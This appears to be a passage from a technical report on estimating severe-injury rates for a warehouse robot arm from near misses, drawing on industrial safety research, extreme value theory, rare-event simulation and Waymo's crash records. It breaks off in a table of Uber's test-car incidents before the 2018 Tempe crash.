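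Only toppling counts as a high-energy hazard by these thresholds, but relying on them alone would be dangerous, since a 20-kilogram box could kill someone if it landed on their head. The thresholds indicate the most likely result, but a company aiming for one severe injury per 10 million hours also has to consider unlikely ones. Energy also has a different effect when concentrated on a small or vulnerable part of the body.

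Crushing is the clearest exception. A robot that rolls into someone at 0.3 metres per second has 18 joules of kinetic energy, but if its motors keep pushing, it can pin the person against a rack. A force of 1,000 newtons acting over 5 centimetres does 50 joules of work, a tenth of the lowest threshold, and could still badly injure a person's chest. Robot makers should therefore record force, duration and the part of the body affected as well as energy.

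Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose measuring how well a workplace controls its high-energy hazards, without waiting for injuries. An observer lists the hazards above 1,500 joules and counts those with a safeguard that works even if a worker makes a mistake. The safeguard can be a solid barrier, but not a warning sign or training. In their example, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipe faced nine such hazards and had adequate safeguards against five, for a score of 56%. They are promoting their own measure, which they call an initial attempt. A robot maker could use the same idea to check, before a robot topples, whether its safeguard against toppling works.

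### Rating what a minor incident could have done

Many companies rate each minor incident for serious-injury potential, meaning whether it could credibly have killed or maimed someone. This separates the incident with the lifted wheels from the one with the brushed sleeve, and it doesn't require the precise probabilities used in the nuclear programme. Energy thresholds can help, but someone still has to decide which other circumstances could plausibly have been different.

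This judgement proved difficult on British railways. Staff using the confidential reporting system that Wright helped to develop rated the possible consequences of each incident they reported, and judged a third of the incidents potentially fatal. Wright suggests that some exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, while others imagined every possible failure happening at once. The system's administrators then tried a rating scale of their own, but it was unreliable and its results depended on who used it.

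False alarms matter because dangerous incidents are usually a small minority. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 incidents could credibly have caused severe harm, and raters flag 90% of these but also 10% of the other 980. They flag 116 incidents, of which only 18 are dangerous. If better rater training then halves the false alarms, the number of flagged incidents falls by 42%, even though the robot is just as dangerous as before.

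Raters also need a rule for incidents in which luck prevented harm. When a train passed a red signal, railway staff recorded the incident as harmless if the track layout prevented a collision, even though the same mistake elsewhere could have killed people. A robot maker would make a similar error if it rated every time a robot nearly toppled in an empty aisle as harmless, without considering how often people are there.

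Some evidence suggests that potential severity helps to identify incidents with shared causes. In a 1998 study that Wright reviews, Kaplan and colleagues compared near misses and actual events among 371 reports from blood transfusion services. The causes of near misses that could have led to death or serious harm did not differ significantly from the causes of events that did. Among events with no actual or potential ill effects, the causes did differ significantly. But the study used only three broad categories of cause (technical, human and organisational) and a very strict significance threshold, both of which make causes look more alike.

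### Personal injuries and the Texas City explosion

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while starting up a unit, and the vapour ignited. The refinery's rate of personal injuries had been low, but such injuries come mostly from hazards like slips and falls. A panel led by James Baker later reviewed safety at BP's refineries and concluded that managing workplace safety effectively does not ensure that a company controls the hazards of its chemical processes (cited in Clay, Garcia and colleagues, *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, 2020).

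Other chemical plants show a similar separation. Wright cites a 1993 study that found no correlation between lost-time injuries and chemical leaks, within or between companies. The safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all lost-time injuries at one Dutch plant happened during activities such as walking around or using the stairs.

However, an injury can reveal a major hazard if that hazard caused it. Clay and colleagues describe two British workers who went to investigate a chlorine alarm without breathing protection. Both needed time off work, and one was briefly in hospital. Chlorine had flowed backwards through a water pipe after pumps and seals failed. Several of the operator's own hazard studies had missed this route. The operator argued that it would not have had to report the leak if nobody had been hurt, but the regulator disagreed.

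The regulator also recorded the opposite case, in which a distillery lost about 2,000 litres of strong alcohol through a broken sight glass. A containment wall caught the alcohol before it could ignite. Nobody was hurt, so an injury count would have missed the event. Injury counts also overrepresent equipment that people often work on, such as filters, compared with remote pipes. Similarly, a robot maker that counted only contacts with people would miss robots that toppled over in empty aisles.

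### Shared causes within one hazard

In the bow-tie, every outcome of a hazard follows from the same central event, so a safeguard that prevents the event can prevent both minor and severe injuries. Such a safeguard lowers rᵢ, the rate of incidents, in the sum over hazards. Safeguards that act after the event change cᵢ, the chance that an incident turns severe. If an update makes the mobile arm drive more slowly with heavy loads and near-topplings become half as common, the company can reasonably expect fewer crushed legs from toppling. The update may not affect how often the arm pins someone against a rack, which is a different hazard.

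This inference can still fail if "toppling" or "contact" covers events with different causes. For example, most light contacts might happen because the robot detects a person slightly late, while the few violent ones happen because it doesn't detect the person at all. An update that speeds up detection would then prevent many bruises but few severe injuries. Whether a learned policy's small and severe failures differ in this way is a separate empirical question.

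Checking whether minor and severe incidents have different causes takes more severe incidents than a company is likely to have. Suppose a cause accounts for 14% of minor incidents and 5% of severe ones, as equipment did on the railways. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a company would need about 160 incidents of each kind, with one cause assigned to each incident. A company should not wait for 160 robots to topple beside workers. It could instead compare stops that barely lifted a wheel with those that almost tipped the robot over, and look for causes that become more common as the robot gets closer to falling.

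## Extrapolating from how close near misses came to harm

A mobile arm that stops 5 centimetres from a worker has come closer to injuring someone than one that stops 50 centimetres away, but a count of near misses gives both events the same weight. Instead of counting near misses, traffic engineers can measure how close each one came to a collision, then extrapolate to estimate how often collisions will happen. If this works for robots, a company could estimate its rate of contacts with people from its own near misses, without relying on a ratio from another machine or workplace.

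### Measuring closeness on the road

A common measure of closeness is time to collision. John Hayward introduced it in 1972 as the time two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their present speeds and path, according to Antonsson (2024), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*. When one car follows another,

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car that is 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If its driver brakes soon enough to avoid a crash, this time falls to a minimum and then rises. The minimum shows how close the event came to a crash.

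Time to collision suits cars in the same lane but often fails at intersections. Two cars can cross the same spot half a second apart without ever being on an exact collision course, so their time to collision is infinite throughout. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends combining several measures at urban intersections. One option is post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it. In this example, it would be half a second.

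*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) describes the brake threat number, which, unlike the other two measures, accounts for how hard a vehicle can brake. It is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking the vehicle can manage. When it is above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

Researchers can now extract near misses automatically from traffic recordings. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used vehicle trajectories from 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. Their program treats each vehicle as a rectangle and projects its motion forward in small steps, assuming constant acceleration and steering. If a corner of one rectangle comes very close to a corner of another, the program records the time until that moment as the time to collision. Because this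 check compares only corners, it could miss a car about to hit the middle of another car's side. The program also calculates the time to collision with kerbs and medians, because many severe crashes happen when a vehicle leaves the road. It then keeps only the lowest value in each time window, since a single near miss can produce dozens of low readings.

### Near-crashes, hard braking and recorded crashes

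Measuring closeness is useful only if close events are related to crashes. Much of the evidence comes from the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving in the United States. The study counted an event as a near-crash if it required a rapid evasive manoeuvre. As a guide, a manoeuvre was rapid if it involved braking harder than 0.5 g or steering that caused a sideways acceleration above 0.4 g.

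Guo, Klauer and McGill (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, used these data to test whether near-crashes could supplement crashes in estimates of what makes driving dangerous. They found a strong relationship between how often a factor contributed to near-crashes and how often it contributed to crashes. But estimates that combined the two consistently understated the risks. One possible reason is that distracted drivers brake late or not at all, which turns would-be near-crashes into crashes. A robot that failed to detect people would similarly have more contacts and fewer emergency stops. Guo, Klauer and McGill still thought near-crashes were useful for identifying the most dangerous factors when a study has too few crashes.

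A more serious problem is that analysts have to decide which events are close enough to count, and their choices can introduce bias. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* tested the same data for this bias by checking whether the near-crashes were statistically consistent with the crashes. It found a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which the recorded car almost hit the vehicle ahead.

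*Crashes and crash-surrogate events* estimated the ratio of crashes to near-crashes from the circumstances of each event instead of assuming a fixed ratio. The predicted number of crashes matched the observed number reasonably well, but the model used only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes. A later study at Virginia Tech, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, concluded that near-crashes can inform safety models specifically for events of high or moderate severity. This fits the evidence from American mines, where the near misses that predicted deaths were mostly roof falls and other dangerous events.

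Hard braking is much easier to record than near-crashes, because nobody has to review a video. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car software, in September 2025. The crash data covered ten years and about 1.7 million crashes. The researchers, most of them at Google, used the model

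expected crashes = vehicle-miles × exp(a + b × log(hard-braking rate) + other road features)

The other features included the type of road, the number of lanes and whether the segment had a ramp. The coefficient b was positive and statistically significant in both states, at 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, so a tenfold rise in the hard-braking rate could correspond to 26% to 70% more crashes in Virginia, but only 2% to 5% more in California.

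The paper's main example is a stretch of freeway near San Francisco where two busy streams of traffic merge. It had over 80 crashes in ten years and more than 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways. Yet that much extra braking would raise the expected number of crashes by at most 9%, by the California coefficient, while a ramp would raise it about 3.5-fold.

The study's braking and crash data come from different periods, so it can detect only lasting differences between places, such as those caused by a badly designed merge. It cannot show whether crashes fall when hard braking falls, which a robot maker needs to know to judge an update. It also does not separate severe crashes from minor ones.

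### Ranking places and estimating a rate

To decide which junctions to fix first, a road authority only needs a measure that tends to be higher at the more dangerous ones. But a robot maker with a target of one severe injury per 10 million hours needs an absolute rate, which requires knowing how often a close event becomes a collision.

In the Google study, the average number of hard-braking events per crash varied widely by road type. California had about 600 per crash on freeways and about 4,000 on local roads, so an engineer who applied the local ratio to the freeways would underestimate their crashes almost sevenfold. Ranking roads by hard braking can also put them in the wrong order for crashes. If the published averages are correct, Virginia's highways without controlled access had less hard braking per mile than its freeways but three times as many crashes.

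Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, concluded that measures such as time to collision are reliable for ranking events by severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree about which threshold indicates danger.

Antonsson objects to acceleration data more generally, because they contain no information about other road users. A skilled driver may brake hard to avoid a child, and an inattentive driver may collide without braking. Antonsson's company, Streetscope, offers a competing measure, but the objection applies well to robots, because a mobile arm that never detects a worker will not brake for one.

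### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. Civil engineers first used it to work out what forces a structure must withstand over a long period. It can also estimate how often the sea will rise above a wall whose top it has never reached. In road safety, contact is the equivalent of the sea reaching the top of the wall.

This approach uses how close each near miss was and assumes that the pattern continues smoothly all the way to contact. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), it needs no accident data and does not assume a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents.

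To apply it to the mobile arm, the company first chooses a threshold, such as a time to collision of 1.5 seconds between the robot and a person. Suppose the robot crosses this threshold once every 10 hours. For each crossing, the company records the excess y, which is 1.5 seconds minus the lowest time to collision. If the lowest value was 1.2 seconds, y is 0.3 seconds. At contact, y is 1.5 seconds.

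The company then fits a curve to the excesses. For a wide range of processes, if the threshold is extreme enough, the excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to contact. The shape ξ describes whether this decline speeds up or slows down. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each tenth of a second closer to contact reduces the number of events by the same factor. The closest events are rarer than this formula gives if ξ is negative, and more common if ξ is positive.

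Finally, the company sets y to 1.5 seconds and calculates the probability that a near miss ends in contact. If σ is 0.25 seconds, y/σ is 6. The table shows how much this probability depends on the shape parameter.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss ends in contact | Average time between contacts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 0.0001 | 95,000 hours |
| 0 | about 0.0025 | 4,000 hours |
| 0.1 | about 0.009 | 1,100 hours |

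The highest estimate is almost 90 times the lowest. At ξ = −0.2 the probability would be zero, because the largest excess the curve allows is 1.25 seconds. A company could therefore fit a curve that gives contact zero probability, even though contact is physically possible.

The three shapes in the table are also hard to tell apart. When ξ is near zero, the standard error of its estimate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of near misses above the threshold. With 100 near misses the standard error is 0.1, so the data could easily fit all three rows. With 10,000 near misses, ξ would be known to within about 0.02 and, for a fixed σ, the probability of contact to within a factor of about two. Collecting that many at one near miss every 10 hours would take 100,000 hours, or about six weeks for a hundred robots. That is quick enough to repeat after a major update, but not after every small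 one.

A threshold that is too lenient lets in ordinary encounters, which may follow a different pattern from real near misses, but one that is too strict leaves few events to analyse. Åsljung explains that analysts usually take the most lenient threshold at which the curve still fits well, often by looking for a range of thresholds over which the estimated shape stays constant. This relies partly on experience. Anis and colleagues avoided choosing a threshold by modelling the closest event in each time window, but this method requires choosing the window's length.

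### Checking the extrapolation

The most direct test compares the estimated number of collisions with the actual number. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) estimated the rate of rear-end collisions using only the near-collisions from a field test in which people drove 250,000 kilometres. Their estimate was reasonable compared with crash statistics.

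This is encouraging, but the data supported two different fits. When the researchers used only the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. The researchers plausibly attributed this to the drivers being trained testers, but a poor extrapolation could produce the same result. In *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, a thesis on the method, Åsljung (2017) notes that the work covered only rear-end collisions and human drivers, and that the effect of sensor errors still needed study.

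The answer also depends on the measure of closeness. *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2016) compared a measure based on the collision itself with one based on the point at which a collision becomes inevitable, and found the second more robust. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) confirmed on more data that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions.

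One likely reason is that a crash can become unavoidable before the time to collision reaches zero. A car closing at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to avoid a collision, so it must start braking at least about 0.6 seconds before impact. A curve that continues smoothly down to zero treats some events past that point as near misses and so predicts too few crashes.

Researchers can also test a fitted curve on near misses alone, by checking how well it predicts the closest ones. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this with sensor data from Waymo's driverless cars. The model predicted too many near misses at the most severe thresholds and too few at milder ones. For a safety demonstration, overestimating severe near misses is less dangerous than underestimating them. But if a curve fits poorly within the range of the data, there is little reason to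 trust it beyond that.

Tests against crash records can be weaker than they appear. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) scores predictions partly by how many fall within the 95% confidence interval of the actual annual number of crashes. For a site with two crashes in a year, the interval runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so two predictions could differ thirtyfold and both count as correct. The study also reports the average size of the errors, which is more informative.

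Li, Cao and their co-authors acknowledge that extreme value theory has been used to estimate crash risk from near misses, but object that it relies on strong assumptions about the shape of the tail that are hard to verify. The table above supports this objection, because a company with no contacts has no data at the end of the curve that matters most. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce road testing of automated driving and finds that none can fully replace road testing.

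The method may be more useful as an early warning. In a 2022 thesis, Åsljung used it to monitor a simulated fleet after release and withdraw driving software that appeared too dangerous. This exposed people to significantly less risk than waiting for actual failures, because the monitor stopped unsafe software sooner. A false alarm from such a monitor would interrupt the company's operations for a while, but a falsely reassuring estimate before release could lead to a worker losing a leg.

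### From contact to severe injury

Even a perfect estimate of the contact rate would not show how often severe harm occurs. Antonsson quotes an earlier researcher, Brown, who pointed out that the minimum time to collision is zero whether a car barely nudges another or hits it at 70 miles per hour. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions*, for example, extrapolated from near misses to 2.3–3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres driven by automated vehicles, but that figure does not indicate how many of those pedestrians would be badly hurt.

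The calculation therefore needs another factor:

severe injuries per hour = near misses per hour × P(contact, given a near miss) × P(severe injury, given contact)

The last probability depends largely on impact speed. An injury-risk curve gives the chance of a particular injury at each speed, usually from crash records or laboratory tests. Many such curves have the logistic form

p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bv)))

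where v is the impact speed and a and b are fitted constants. The chance of injury starts near zero, rises steeply over a middle range and levels off near 1.

As an invented example, let a = −9 and b = 3 for the mobile arm, with v in metres per second. The chance of severe injury is then about 1 in 1,800 at 0.5 metres per second and about 1 in 21 at 2 metres per second. If 90% of contacts happen at the lower speed and 10% at the higher one, the average chance is about 1 in 190, and the fast contacts cause nine-tenths of the severe injuries. Using only the average speed, 0.65 metres per second, would give about 1 in 1,150, which underestimates the average chance sixfold.

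Combining this with the earlier table gives one severe injury per 18 million hours if ξ is −0.1, one per 770,000 hours if it is 0, and one per 210,000 hours if it is 0.1. The company's target is one per 10 million hours, so whether the robot appears to meet it depends on ξ, which 100 near misses are too few to determine.

The company also cannot assume that contacts happen at the same speeds as near misses. In most near misses, the robot avoided contact by slowing down, but a robot that has not detected a person may hit them at full speed. One remedy is to record how fast the robot would have been moving at contact if it had not braked. The curve must also suit the people and body parts involved, since an impact that bruises a shoulder could seriously injure an eye. Curves based on impact speed do not cover pinning.

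### Near misses as steps in a simulation

Simulation can estimate rare events without extrapolating a curve. Suppose the mobile arm touches a person in 1 approach out of 100,000. An engineer who simulated approaches one after another would need about 10 million runs to observe 100 contacts, which would give a relative error of about 10%. Multilevel splitting needs far fewer runs because it uses near misses as intermediate levels on the way to contact.

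The engineer might set levels at 1 metre, 50 centimetres, 25 centimetres, 10 centimetres and contact. The simulator first runs 1,000 approaches. If about 100 of them come within 1 metre, it saves the complete state of each at that moment and starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random disturbances. It repeats this at every level. If 1 run in 10 reaches each next level, then

P(contact) = 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

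This takes 5,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 21%. Simple simulation would need about 2.2 million runs to match that. The actual error is larger because runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other. Small errors at each level also multiply. If the chance of reaching each level were 12% instead of 10%, contact would be 2.5 times as likely.

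Åsljung's 2022 thesis used a related method called subset simulation. It ranks simulated scenarios by how close they came to a collision, keeps a fixed share of the closest, makes random changes to them and repeats the process. The thesis tested the method on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, in simulations where other cars cut in front. All the closeness measures gave estimates fairly near the true failure rate. The choice of measure matters less here than in extreme value theory, because the method mainly uses the order of the scenarios rather than their exact closeness values.

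Splitting can fail if severe events do not pass through the levels. Suppose that in 1 approach out of 10,000 the arm has gripped a heavy box badly and topples onto the person from over a metre away. The true chance of contact is then about 11 in 100,000. But the first 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of including no such grip. The simulator would then refine ordinary close passes and report about 1 in 100,000, an elevenfold underestimate. Adding tilt as a separate measure would help, but only if the engineer has thought of toppling.

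Importance sampling is the other way to make rare failures common in a simulation. It weights each run by its probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the altered simulation. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applied it to an automatic braking system that used a camera to detect the car ahead, and counted any gap below 2 metres as a crash.

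| Simulation method | Runs that crashed | Estimated chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Crude importance sampling | 77 of 100 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Adaptive importance sampling | 52 of 100 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The adaptive version used intermediate thresholds, much as splitting does, to identify which detection failures were most likely to cause a crash. The crude version produced more crashes, but in extremely improbable ways. Its estimate was lower by a factor of about 10³³, although its reported standard error was less than a fifth of the estimate. A small error bar therefore does not show that a simulation has found the most likely way to fail. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) similarly warns that a badly chosen altered distribution can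 make an estimate less precise than one from ordinary simulation.

Even the adaptive estimate applies only to causes that the simulator contains. Innes and Ramamoorthy assumed that the detector was the only source of randomness, and acknowledged that their model of it left out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. They also described a detector that is 99% accurate and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle in 20 successive images. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if low sun blinds the camera for a second in one in a million approaches, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶.

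Other methods have the same limitation. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure relative to a model of the disturbances, and Scher and colleagues' method for robots requires knowing the probability distribution of each disturbance. Li, Cao and colleagues add that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. Simulators may therefore rarely or never combine a slippery floor, delayed braking and poor visibility, even if these conditions often occur together in practice.

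### What a robot arm could measure

For a mobile arm, the simplest measure of closeness is the separation distance between the robot and the nearest person. The robot's sensors may already track this distance, which reaches zero at contact. But a small distance is not always a near miss, because an arm handing a box to a worker comes within a few centimetres by design. Åsljung's 2017 thesis notes that a closeness measure must be comparable between equally threatening situations, and a slow handover at 5 centimetres is much less threatening than a fast swing at 30 centimetres. Time to collision or the brake threat number would distinguish these cases better.

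Distance also misses hazards that don't begin with the robot getting close, such as a box that can fall on someone's foot while the arm stays well away. For toppling, the company could divide the robot's deceleration by the deceleration at which it starts to tip. With the earlier figures for the arm, braking at 1 m/s² uses 40% of the limit when the arm holds a box close and about 80% when it holds a heavy one far out. Like the brake threat number, this ratio reflects the remaining margin.

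Measuring contact force would let the company use light contacts as well as near misses. It could extrapolate from the many contacts above 50 newtons to the few that might exceed 500. The extrapolation would fail if the software normally stops the arm at 150 newtons, because contacts above that level would happen only when the stop failed. The company couldn't estimate how often that happens from the forces in ordinary contacts. A force sensor in the wrist would also not detect the base hitting someone's shin.

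A more basic problem is that the robot can measure its distance only from people it detects. If it fails to detect a worker and passes 10 centimetres away at full speed, its log may show an empty aisle. The extrapolation would then leave out some of the most dangerous near misses. The company could check for this by installing separate cameras in a few warehouses and comparing the close passes they record with those in the robot's log.

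## Minor and serious crashes of driverless cars

Driverless cars have run long enough to have serious accidents of their own, so their operators have less need to extrapolate from near misses. They have the largest public record of minor and serious events of any machines that run on learned software, partly because American regulators have required operators to report crashes since 2021. Researchers can use this record to test borrowed severity ratios, by checking whether the ratio for human drivers would have predicted the serious crashes of driverless cars.

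### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 11 million hours, a little over a third of the hours the mobile arm would have to operate without a severe injury to demonstrate that it meets its target.

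Waymo compares its number of crashes with a benchmark, the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An injury crash is one in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, reported an injury. A serious-injury crash is one in which police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which are enough to calculate the approximate counts and ratios in the table.

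| | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (841 fewer) |
| Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (357 fewer) |
| Serious-injury crashes | 58 | 3 | 95% (55 fewer) |
| Injury crashes per serious-injury crash | 18 | 61 | |
| Injury crashes per airbag crash | 2.3 | 2.3 | |

The human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes predicts about 10 serious crashes among Waymo's 183 injury crashes, but Waymo had three. If 10 were the true average, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 1%. The human ratio erred on the side of caution, but applying Waymo's ratio to human drivers would have been dangerous, because it predicts only 17 serious crashes when they would have had 58.

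Three events are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's true ratio could be between about 21 to 1 and about 300 to 1. The count may also rise, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" rather than serious if it cannot get the police report in time.

Underreporting also makes the comparison less certain. Waymo raised the human injury-crash count to account for a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, but it didn't adjust the counts of serious-injury or airbag crashes. If some serious crashes also go unreported, the true human ratio is below 18 and differs more from Waymo's. But Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by locality. If 42% of injury crashes in these cities went unreported, the human ratio would be about 21, and chance could just about explain the difference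 from Waymo's.

The ratio for human drivers was between 17 and 20 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, although the rate of injury crashes differed more than threefold among those cities. In Atlanta it was 29. A ratio from human drivers in one city would therefore have worked reasonably well for human drivers in most of the others, but it worked badly for software driving on the same streets.

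The choice of severe event also matters. Using the human ratio to predict Waymo's airbag crashes instead of its serious injuries would have given 78, and there were about 80. The match may be partly luck, since only the injury count is adjusted for underreporting. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself fell by 95%, much like serious injuries. This is likely because when a car rear-ends a Waymo, it is mostly the other car's airbags that inflate.

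Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. It has driven just under the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need.

### Different kinds of crash

The software did not reduce every kind of crash equally. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
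|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of the benchmark's. Intersection crashes make up 8% of Waymo's and 39% of the benchmark's. This large difference favours Waymo because intersection crashes tend to be more violent. The benchmark has about 60 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes at intersections, but only 34 per 100 for front-to-rear crashes.

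The change in the mix of crash types probably explains much of the difference between 18 and 61, but the published figures cannot show how much. Waymo does not break down serious injuries by crash type, and three would be too few to compare anyway. Within each type, Waymo's crashes may also have been less severe than those of human drivers.

There is some evidence that minor and more serious injuries tend to occur in different circumstances. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, trained a model to predict injuries in 1,477 crashes of automated vehicles. Its predictions for the less severe classes depended mainly on what the vehicle collided with and how it had been moving. For moderate or worse injuries, the speed limit and the operating context mattered more. These associations come from one model, trained partly on artificial records because real injuries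 were so rare, and are weak evidence about causes.

### Collisions at under 1 mph

Scrapes and bumps are much more common than injury crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Such collisions usually cause only dents and scratches. No reliable comparable figure exists for human drivers, since they rarely report them.

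The number of reported minor collisions also depends on the reporting rules. Until June 2025, operators had to report any crash that damaged property. Under the new rules, as Waymo (2025) explains, they must report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, if the automated car struck something, or if no other vehicle was involved. For example, operators no longer have to report a crash in which another car bumps into a stopped Waymo and causes $500 of damage, but they would have to if the Waymo had bumped into the other car. The number of reports will therefore fall even if the driving stays the same, and a larger share of them will be crashes in which the automated car struck something. For this reason, Waymo has stopped comparing its total of minor crashes with a human benchmark.

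### A check by an insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, used a different method to make the records comparable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 involving automated vehicles from several companies. They first removed incidents that were on private property, happened while a human was driving the automated vehicle, or were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known company's name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159, or 22%.

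Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost exactly the reduction reported on Waymo's own site. The two analyses handled unreported human crashes differently, so their agreement is reassuring on that point, but it doesn't verify the raw data because both relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

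The study supports the view that crash types differ in severity. The researchers judged 72% of T-bone crashes, in which one vehicle hits the side of another, serious enough for a police report, but only 20% of front-to-rear crashes. Under the same reporting rules, about 35% of the crashes reported by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, met that standard, compared with 18% of Waymo's. A ratio of minor to more serious crashes from one fleet would therefore have been off by a factor of two for the other.

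Empty seats also affect how often a crash injures someone. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and 6 of those (19%) caused or may have caused an injury. Among the 33 crashes of occupied cars, 15 (45%) did, compared with 42% of the human drivers' crashes. The numbers are small, but they suggest that when a Waymo is occupied, a crash of this size is about as likely to hurt somebody as a human driver's.

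### Cars that others hit from behind

Early automated test cars had a high rate of one kind of minor crash, being struck from behind. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, studied California's crash reports from 2014 to early 2020. Other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers in a study that recorded everyday driving. In business and industrial areas, which were comparable to the test cars' surroundings, the human rate was 7.6. Most of the automated cars had already stopped when they were hit, so Goodall suspected that when and where they stopped contributed more to the crashes than sudden braking did.

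In the IIHS study, by contrast, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers' cars. The 95% interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so there may be no real difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, though this figure is based on only two crashes.

The two studies differ too much to show that driverless cars solved the problem. Goodall counted every contact, while IIHS counted only crashes worth reporting to the police. Goodall's cars were also older and mostly had a human supervisor. Still, anyone who had used the early count of rear-end bumps to estimate danger would have rated automated cars almost five times worse than human drivers, yet Waymo's later injury record is far better than that of human drivers.

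### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

Averages can hide a rare failure that kills someone, and two well-known cases show that an earlier record of minor crashes may give little warning of it. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator behind the wheel was looking down, and federal investigators concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

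The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the collision.

| Earlier crash or incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
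| A passing pedestrian damaged the stopped test car | 2 |
| The test car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane | 1 |
| The operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car | 1 |

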